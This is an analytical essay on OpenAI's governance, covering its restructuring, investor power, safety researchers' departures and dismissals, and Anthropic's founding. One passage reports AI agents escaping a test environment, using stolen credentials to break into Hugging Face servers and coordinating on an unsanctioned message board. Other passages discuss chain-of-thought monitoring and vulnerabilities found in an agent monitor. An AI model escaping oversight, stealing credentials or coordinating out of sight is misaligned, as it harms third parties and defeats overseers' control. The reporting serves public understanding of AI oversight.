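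The former OpenAI employees and charities that objected had no vote and no money to withhold. They wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Page Hedley, a former employee, helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the nonprofit's directors were already putting profit first. It cited OpenAI's lobbying against state regulation and the appointment to the board of an executive from the investment firm BlackRock.

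Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission makes all of humanity its beneficiaries. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. The objectors' letters and Musk's lawsuit were also putting pressure on OpenAI, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit.

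They agreed not to oppose the final plan in return for 20 commitments. These included the powers over safety and the separate directors described earlier, as well as several further conditions:

- The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit and follow the OpenAI Charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead.
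- Most of its directors must be independent of management.
- The nonprofit gets access to the company's research, models and employees.
- Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's offices every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and pay for experts to help the attorneys general assess it.

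Bonta told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had also committed to stay in California. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The Charter's promise to stop competing is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI did not put it in the company's certificate of incorporation.

OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* lists several concessions that Microsoft seems to have won in exchange. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Microsoft (2025) also announced that it could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its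 right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

| Party | What it could withhold | What it gained | What it gave up or failed to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Consent | About 27% of the company with no cap on returns; rights to the technology after AGI | Right of first refusal on computing |
| SoftBank and its co-investors | Up to $20 billion | Convertible shares in the new company, without capped profits | Any right to appoint directors |
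| Attorneys general | A promise not to oppose the plan | 20 commitments and regular meetings | The nonprofit's direct management of the business |
| Former staff and charities | Public support | A nonprofit that still appoints the directors | Nonprofit governance of AGI |
| The nonprofit | Its board's approval | 26% of the company, and a warrant for more shares | All profits above the investors' caps |

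When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion and Microsoft's about $135 billion. Although Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, the Foundation alone appoints the directors. In December, SoftBank paid the rest of its investment, which raised its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

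Resource dependence theory explains the influence of Microsoft and SoftBank well, since each supplied something OpenAI could not easily replace. It is less helpful for explaining the power of the attorneys general. Although legal permission can be called a resource, their power came from charity law and would have been the same if OpenAI had needed no outside money. OpenAI's need for money did affect how long it could resist them.

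Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had saved. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Nadella's testimony gives this objection some support. He said he was not aware of the nonprofit having any full-time employees before March 2026, or of it making any grants. The directors' dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, although they had to reverse it.

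### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

Schizer, the former law school dean who testified for Musk, criticised Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the restructuring in 2025. He said the nonprofit gave up significant value in each transaction without adequately evaluating what it got in return. He also questioned whether the terms were fair to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more if the board had done its job, The Mendocino Voice reported.

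The $200 billion figure is plausible. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before they put in new money in early 2026, and 26% of that is $190 billion. But the figure does not resolve Schizer's complaint, which was about what the nonprofit had given up and whether anyone had worked out its value. Jackson also argued that Schizer could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. That is a fair objection to any claim about the right price, but it does not show that the board evaluated the deal.

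The nonprofit gave up a stake that is hard to value. It had owned about 2% of the old company and was entitled to all profit above the caps on investors' returns. As a hypothetical example, the caps might have given investors the first $500 billion of profit and the nonprofit everything above that. If the company made $300 billion in profit over its lifetime, the nonprofit would receive nothing under this old arrangement, but its new 26% share would be worth $78 billion. If the company made $2 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $1.5 trillion under the old arrangement and $520 billion under the new one. The two arrangements would be worth the same to the nonprofit if lifetime profit were about $676 billion.

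The exchange was good for the nonprofit if OpenAI turns out to be moderately profitable and bad if it becomes enormously profitable, because the old rights paid most if AGI creates vast wealth, which is the future OpenAI says it is working towards. thezvi made a harsher version of this argument in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, comparing the deal to a mugging in which the mugger settles for half of your money. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, instead stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a route to major resources before AGI arrives. The nonprofit could also sell ordinary shares more easily than a claim on distant profits.

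The warrant may make up some of the difference. It gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares or fully disclosed the old caps, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the difference the warrant would cover. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed, which could influence the Foundation's safety committee when it decides whether to hold back a model.

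The trial did not resolve the dispute. The judge disallowed most questions to Nadella and Taylor about the attorneys general and limited what lawyers could ask about the 2025 restructuring, which took place after Musk sued. The jury then decided the case on timing.

### How Microsoft lost its exclusivity

OpenAI had started to find other suppliers before the restructuring was complete. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a project with SoftBank to build data centres in the United States, and that summer it agreed to use Google's cloud. In February 2026 it raised $110 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The round reached $122 billion in March, almost ten times Microsoft's original $13 billion investment. Microsoft took part, but as one of more than two dozen investors.

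Amazon's investment came with a commercial deal. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's cloud also became the only outside cloud service to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. The analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute this arrangement but took no legal action.

On 27 April 2026, two months after the Amazon announcement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. Microsoft (2026) set out the new terms.

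| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Excluded AGI | Until 2032, including after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | No longer matters for payments |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Continued under the original agreement | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030 whatever happens, up to a cap |
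| Sales through other clouds | Restricted | Allowed for some products | Allowed for all products, with Azure normally first |

Emerson's theory predicts this direction of change. Once OpenAI could get money and computing from Amazon, Microsoft could no longer insist on terms that kept Amazon out. But Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described as the exchange for ending exclusivity. A declaration of AGI would also no longer stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

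Quartz (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and The Information put the cap on total payments at $38 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in autumn 2026. If the share applies to all of it, OpenAI owes roughly $10 billion a year and would reach the cap in less than four years even without growing. Faster growth would end the payments sooner, so OpenAI now keeps most of the benefit of its success, and Microsoft benefits mainly as a shareholder.

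### What Microsoft still needs

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI grew as OpenAI came to need Microsoft less. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, and at the end of that period OpenAI owed it $6 billion, according to the annual filing cited in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

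Microsoft's AI business depends much more heavily on OpenAI than Microsoft as a whole does. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Because this figure measures revenue, and Microsoft does not publish its profit margin on sales to OpenAI, it may overstate what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI left.

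OpenAI has also contracted to buy $250 billion of Azure services, which limits its freedom to leave Microsoft. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, these purchases are important to Microsoft, but OpenAI has limited discretion over them. The contract protects Microsoft only to the extent that OpenAI can pay, which depends on other investors.

Microsoft has been developing its own models as a substitute for OpenAI's. In October 2026, its AI chief told staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan 2026). These models make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's technology, but they do not replace the revenue it gets from OpenAI as a customer.

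| Period | OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft | Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | High: by Nadella's account, nobody else was willing to fund it | Low: a modest investment in outside research |
| 2022–2023 | Very high: $10 billion more, and the computers its products ran on | Rising: computing diverted from Microsoft's own teams |
| 2024 | High: no comparable supplier yet | High: OpenAI's models in its products, and rights that AGI could end |
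| 2025 | Falling for computing, but OpenAI needed its consent to restructure | High until October, then lower once its rights survived AGI |
| 2026 | Moderate: Amazon and Google also supply computing | Lower for technology, higher for revenue |

The ratings in this table are judgements, because nobody has directly measured how much each company depends on the other. They suggest why the two companies kept renegotiating instead of going to court. By 2025 each could seriously damage the other, but would have suffered from doing so.

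### A wider circle of investors

Finding more suppliers reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, but its total need for money grew. By July 2026 it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI has also developed its own chip with the semiconductor company Broadcom, for running trained models. This should eventually give it an alternative to its existing suppliers, but it has to pay for the chips first.

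SoftBank is now among the investors with the most to lose. Its planned total investment of $64.6 billion would give it about 13% of OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It borrowed all of the $10 billion it paid in July 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). In 2025 SoftBank could threaten to withhold money if OpenAI did not restructure. A similar threat would be less believable now, because a funding crisis at OpenAI would leave SoftBank with loans to repay and a stake that was losing value.

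New investors face no such losses, and many stayed away in autumn 2026. In September OpenAI began seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had cut its target to about $20 billion by the end of October. OpenAI also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion by early November and then gave investors more time. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, quotes a financial adviser who described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

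OpenAI plans to list on the stock market in the first half of 2027. A listing would let it raise money from thousands of investors, few of whom could set conditions as SoftBank did in 2025. Investors could still refuse to pay the price OpenAI wants for its shares.

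## Safety researchers in dispute with OpenAI's leadership

In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and they got the chief executive they wanted. The company's safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under human control, have since had much less success in trying to change the company's direction, though some resigned and some wrote public letters. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, two of whom had worked on an investigation by an outside evaluator.

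### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how members and customers of a declining organisation choose between exit, or leaving, and voice, which he defined as an attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". In Nigeria, he had seen exit fail to make a firm improve, although economists mostly trusted it to do so. The state railway served its customers badly, and those who minded most switched to trucks. The railway, which could fall back on public money, did not improve.

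Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. Some managers may even be glad to see their critics go. But voice is also weak when exit is impossible, because managers can ignore people who have nowhere else to go. Hirschman thought loyalty helped by delaying exit, which gives members time to press for change while they can still threaten to leave.

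Suppose a researcher values her present job at 70 points, or 130 if the company accepts her objections, and a job elsewhere at 100. If the company accepts them with probability p, staying and objecting is worth 70 + 60p, which is better than leaving only if p is above 0.5. If loyalty adds 15 points to staying whatever the company decides, p needs to be above only 0.25. If she has no such loyalty and a rival raises its offer to 115 points, p needs to be above 0.75.

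Hirschman noticed that some organisations can harm even the people who leave them. He discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, hoping to prevent something worse. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them. They could instead have resigned and kept objecting from outside. OpenAI researchers who fear an AI catastrophe face the same choice, since resigning does not protect them from the company's models.

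### The computing promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In Cyert and March's terms, this was a policy commitment, and it gave researchers who cared about safety a reason to join or stay.

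Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team never received that share. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. The promise was also vague, because OpenAI had not explained how it would spread the computing over the four years. For example, if the company had secured 1,000 units of computing by July 2023, the promise covered 200, or 50 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI's capacity then grew to 4,000 units, 50 would be 1.25% of it.

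Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Sutskever's departure is harder to read as a protest about safety. He had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, and in his farewell he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

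Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, estimated in August that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He described the departures as individuals giving up, not a coordinated walkout. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Some people may have left for ordinary reasons, but if Kokotajlo was right about most of them, they fit Hirschman's account of easy exit. Rival laboratories wanted to hire safety researchers, which made it easier to leave, and each departure left the remaining critics with one fewer ally.

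### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people leaving the company to sign a separation agreement that banned them from revealing its existence and from ever criticising the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox made the terms public on 17 May, three days after Sutskever announced his departure.

Employees who leave a company normally lose only their unvested shares. But OpenAI's staff held units in a holding company, whose founding documents gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' units. A letter to departing employees said they had 60 days to sign a release, which contained the ban on criticism, if they wanted to keep their vested units. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, so even those who kept their units might have no way to sell them. Vox documented a case in which OpenAI gave someone seven days to sign and warned that refusing could affect their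 equity.

| Choice | What the employee risked |
|---|---|
| Stay and object | Dismissal, and with it the unvested units |
| Leave and sign | Unvested units, and the right to criticise OpenAI |
| Leave and refuse to sign | Unvested units, and possibly all the vested ones |

The agreements most heavily penalized leaving and then speaking out, which Hirschman considered the main alternative to staying too long. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

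Vox published documents that OpenAI executives had signed. Altman signed the holding company's founding documents in April 2023, Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon signed the letter about the 60-day deadline, and Brad Lightcap signed the agreement with the ban on criticism. Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, that OpenAI had never carried it out, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". A chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause, so Altman's signature doesn't prove he was lying, but it does make him responsible for what the documents allowed.

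Within a week of the first Vox article, OpenAI wrote to former employees and released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It also told them it would not cancel their vested units. Kwon told staff the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier. If so, OpenAI knew about the clause for weeks before the publicity without releasing the people who had signed.

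### Objecting from outside

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. *A Right to Warn* argued that whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. It asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline.

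In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important matters, including his commitment to OpenAI's Charter. He called the Charter "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company.

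The inference is weak, since a person can mislead staff about an embarrassing contract and still mean what he says about the mission. Markov's motives are also open to question because he had joined Anthropic, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, and he said he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not directly answer the claims about Altman. It said the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same.

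### Where the safety teams went

OpenAI closed or reorganised several other safety teams after Superalignment. Gizmodo compared the turnover among the company's safety leaders to that of the drummers in Spinal Tap, a fictional rock band.

| Team | What happened | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | |
| Mission Alignment | Closed in February 2026 after 16 months; its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" | Its research was "wrapping up" |
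| Safety Systems | Moved under the vice-president of research and safety in mid-2026; its head, Johannes Heidecke, left | Safety staff would have an earlier say in decisions |
| Preparedness | Reportedly split up by August 2026 | OpenAI denies having disbanded it |

Mission Alignment had seven members, according to Tech Brew (2026). The Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. After the Financial Times reported that the team had been broken up, a spokesperson said that research leaders for each kind of risk all reported to the head of safety (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The newspaper and the spokesperson may be describing the same arrangement in different words.

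OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety staff who work inside research can shape a model from the start, whereas a separate team might see it only shortly before launch. Critics answered that staff who report to the head of research are less able to delay a product. Both effects are plausible. Independence matters more than early involvement when researchers and their managers disagree, but less when they agree. Closing a separate safety team is therefore poor evidence that a company has stopped doing safety work, but better evidence of who can overrule the people doing it.

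### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had worked on AI safety before they joined OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied how to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. Such monitoring works only if models keep reasoning in text that people can understand. Balesni was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

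In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

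Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that both had lost their jobs, along with Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects their explanations, and they gave further details in a joint letter.

| Person | Account of the dismissal |
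|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He says he tried to follow policies that were still changing. |
| Wang | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes. |
| Balesni | He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. |

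OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust". It has not published the investigation behind the decision.

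On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's safety committee and two other groups that oversee or advise on safety. They denied leaking the information behind a September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

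They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict METR. The letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff posted in support of Altman in 2023.

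The two sides disagree most sharply about whether a settled rule existed. OpenAI wrote that the three had violated "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". If they are right, OpenAI may have judged Korbak by a rule that did not exist when he acted. That would not settle Wang's case, which concerns an executive's email, and might not settle Balesni's, which concerns other companies.

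OpenAI had itself invited METR in, and it wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". Korbak complains that he was punished for doing his job. But a company can reasonably want an outside investigation and still object to what an employee tells the investigators. Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak disclosed something he should not have. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has kept on other employees who handled information the same way.

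Wang urged colleagues to "take a stand now". Forlini described a debate inside the company, and the three researchers wrote of rumours and of colleagues who were afraid to speak. The published accounts mention no collective threat to resign. Fear would explain this, but so would doubts about the three researchers' version of events. The letter's evidence that employees were afraid to speak comes from people who had already left.

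OpenAI has denied abandoning its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two weeks after the letter, METR published more work with the company, in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. So the dismissals did not stop METR from publishing criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. But the testing may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is weak evidence about the access evaluators have had since.

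### What the law protects

California now protects some of the people who signed or might have signed *A Right to Warn*. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

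A developer may not retaliate against an employee for making such a report or use a contract, including an exit agreement, to prevent one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover telling an outside evaluator such as METR, a rival company or a journalist. Korbak's exchanges with METR and Balesni's with other companies would therefore probably not be protected, unless they had also warned someone in the first group. In their letter, they defend those exchanges as part of their jobs and do not accuse OpenAI of breaking whistleblower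 law.

Anthropic has also had a public critic, a former employee who testified in 2026 and later repeated the warning about AI. CBS News covered this under the label "Anthropic whistleblower". Testifying after leaving is exit followed by voice, which OpenAI's old agreements had made expensive. Former employees no longer risk dismissal, but they also no longer see what the company is doing, so their testimony becomes less informative over time.

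### A few specialists and 747 colleagues

Safety researchers had some power in November 2023. *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*, by Victor and Efrati, reports that Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI, was one of three senior researchers who resigned on the night of Altman's dismissal. His resignation put pressure on the board because hundreds of colleagues were prepared to follow him. Leike's resignation six months later was just as real a sacrifice, but the engineers who built and sold OpenAI's products did not follow him.

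| | Staff in November 2023 | Safety researchers, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 747 of about 770 | Perhaps 14 departures from a group of 30 in 2024; three dismissals in 2026 |
| Timing | A joint threat within three days | Mostly one at a time, over months |
| Demand | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Different requests about computing, publication, contracts and oversight |
| Where they could go | Microsoft had offered to take everyone | Rival laboratories, hired individually |
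| Money | Altman's return would rescue a share sale | Speaking out could cost them their shares |
| What OpenAI would lose | The ability to operate | Expertise and reputation |

The last row probably matters most. In Emerson's terms, OpenAI depended on its staff as a whole to survive, but it depended much less on any one safety researcher. It could release its next model without Leike. Specialists would have more power if the company needed their approval to release a model, because even a handful of them could then block a release.

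Greater numbers alone would not have been enough either. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. They far outnumbered its safety teams and included Jakub Pachocki, by then the chief scientist. But they addressed the government and did not threaten to leave, so OpenAI could let them sign without giving anything up. Many leaders also shared the wish behind the statement, that no company should have to slow down alone.

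A minority can also lose power when its warnings are correct but come before others can see the danger. In 2023, staff could see that a mass departure would wreck OpenAI within days. A safety researcher who warns about a future model, by contrast, is asking colleagues to make a definite sacrifice now to prevent a harm that might not happen.

### Decisions that objectors did change

OpenAI's leaders could fairly reply that this record leaves out the objections they accepted. Resignations and dismissals make news, but if a researcher persuades a manager to delay a release or add a safeguard, neither has much reason to publicise it. The public evidence therefore understates how often researchers change decisions by objecting internally.

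Safety researchers have had some successes. The founders dropped the 2018 token sale after safety staff raised concerns and Musk turned against it. OpenAI's board set up its safety committee eleven days after Leike published his criticism in 2024, though it may have been planning one already. The clearest success is OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit agreements, which Kokotajlo helped to expose by refusing to sign. OpenAI had little to lose by withdrawing them, since it said it had never cancelled anyone's units.

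Objectors won more when someone with power over OpenAI took up their cause, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did during the restructuring. The most important concession they obtained, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors must consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security.

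## How Anthropic's founders built and kept staff loyalty

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. According to Anthropic's prospectus, all seven co-founders were to share the founders' votes after its November 2026 stock market listing. At OpenAI, by contrast, two of the four men who fought over control in 2017 had left by mid-2024. Anthropic's founders have relied on both shared values and money to keep people, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

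### Leaving OpenAI

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and helped lead work on its early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. NDTV reports him as saying he left because his vision for AI differed from OpenAI's and it is better to follow your own. He also left over concern about safety, which he has since made central to Anthropic's public image. To Vima, which carried a Wall Street Journal report on the split, also cites rivalry over power and credit.

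Much of what is known about the rivalry comes from the Journal's reporter Keach Hagey. According to The Decoder's summary of her reporting, Amodei tried to minimise Brockman's influence over the language models and felt that OpenAI denied him recognition and access, for example to a meeting with Barack Obama. Brockman once raised the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei considered this close to treason and nearly resigned, Hvylya reports.

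In March 2020 Altman asked OpenAI's executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power and creating bureaucracy to get her way. Altman, who had read the review in advance, called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered the review point by point, and the quarrel became so bitter that Brockman offered to withdraw it. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* describes another confrontation that year, in which Altman accused the Amodeis of organising complaints about him to the board.

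Sutskever's account is less flattering to Amodei. He wrote in his 2023 memo that Altman neither accepted nor rejected the conditions that Amodei run all of OpenAI's research and that Brockman be fired. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know the precise conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

Sutskever had a personal interest in the matter because, as chief scientist, he would have lost authority if Amodei had taken over all research. According to eWeek, Amodei instead wanted to report directly to the board and never work with Brockman again, and OpenAI refused both conditions. In both accounts Amodei wanted to be free of Brockman, but only in Sutskever's did he seek control of all research. eWeek also gives a possible motive. Altman had reportedly promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would have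 no authority over him, and Amodei then discovered an informal deal that let them fire him.

Amodei could have wanted power because he worried about safety, since a researcher who thinks his employer is careless with a dangerous technology has good reason to want control of it. But if Sutskever remembers correctly, Amodei was also asking colleagues to trust him with a great deal of control, as Musk had in 2017.

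The split also filtered Anthropic's first staff for loyalty. Everyone who followed the Amodeis had given up a job at a leading laboratory and had seen the founders in a conflict. The founders later had to build the same loyalty among thousands of people who had never worked with them at OpenAI.

### Force, pay and shared values

In *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni distinguished three kinds of power that organisations use to get members to follow directives. Coercive power rests on physical force or the threat of it. Remunerative power rests on control over pay and other material rewards. Normative power rests on symbols, such as esteem, prestige and appeals to shared beliefs.

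Members respond differently to each kind of power. Prisoners are typically alienated from the prison, employees calculate what a job is worth to them, and churchgoers feel a moral commitment. Etzioni thought organisations work best when the kind of power fits the members' involvement. A prison that relied on appeals to conscience would have trouble keeping its inmates, and a church that paid people to attend would attract people who came for the money. He also argued that two kinds of power used on the same people tend to weaken each other; someone who becomes rich by serving a cause, for example, may start to treat it as a job.

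Anthropic runs this risk because it uses both pay and shared values to keep the same staff loyal. As expected of a company, it makes little use of force. Even OpenAI's old threat to cancel vested shares was remunerative rather than coercive in Etzioni's scheme, since the penalty was financial.

| Practice at Anthropic | Kind of power | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring for the mission | Normative | Applicants can claim beliefs they do not hold |
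| The chief executive's talks and messages | Normative | Staff can compare his words with his decisions |
| Shares | Remunerative | They also tie the wealth of people who joined for the mission to the company's growth |
| The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth | Normative | The remaining 20% is still a fortune |
| Matching staff donations | Both | The match is worth most to people who already want to give |

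Anthropic's safety promises probably helped it recruit, since critics of the company have written that some people made career decisions because of them. Employees who join because they already believe in a company's purpose need less persuading later, but they may also judge its leaders by that purpose.

Amodei puts a lot of work into explaining himself to staff. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spends at least a third of his time on the company's culture and addresses the whole staff every two weeks. He also writes to them on Slack. OpenAI's directors did almost no such explaining to their staff in November 2023.

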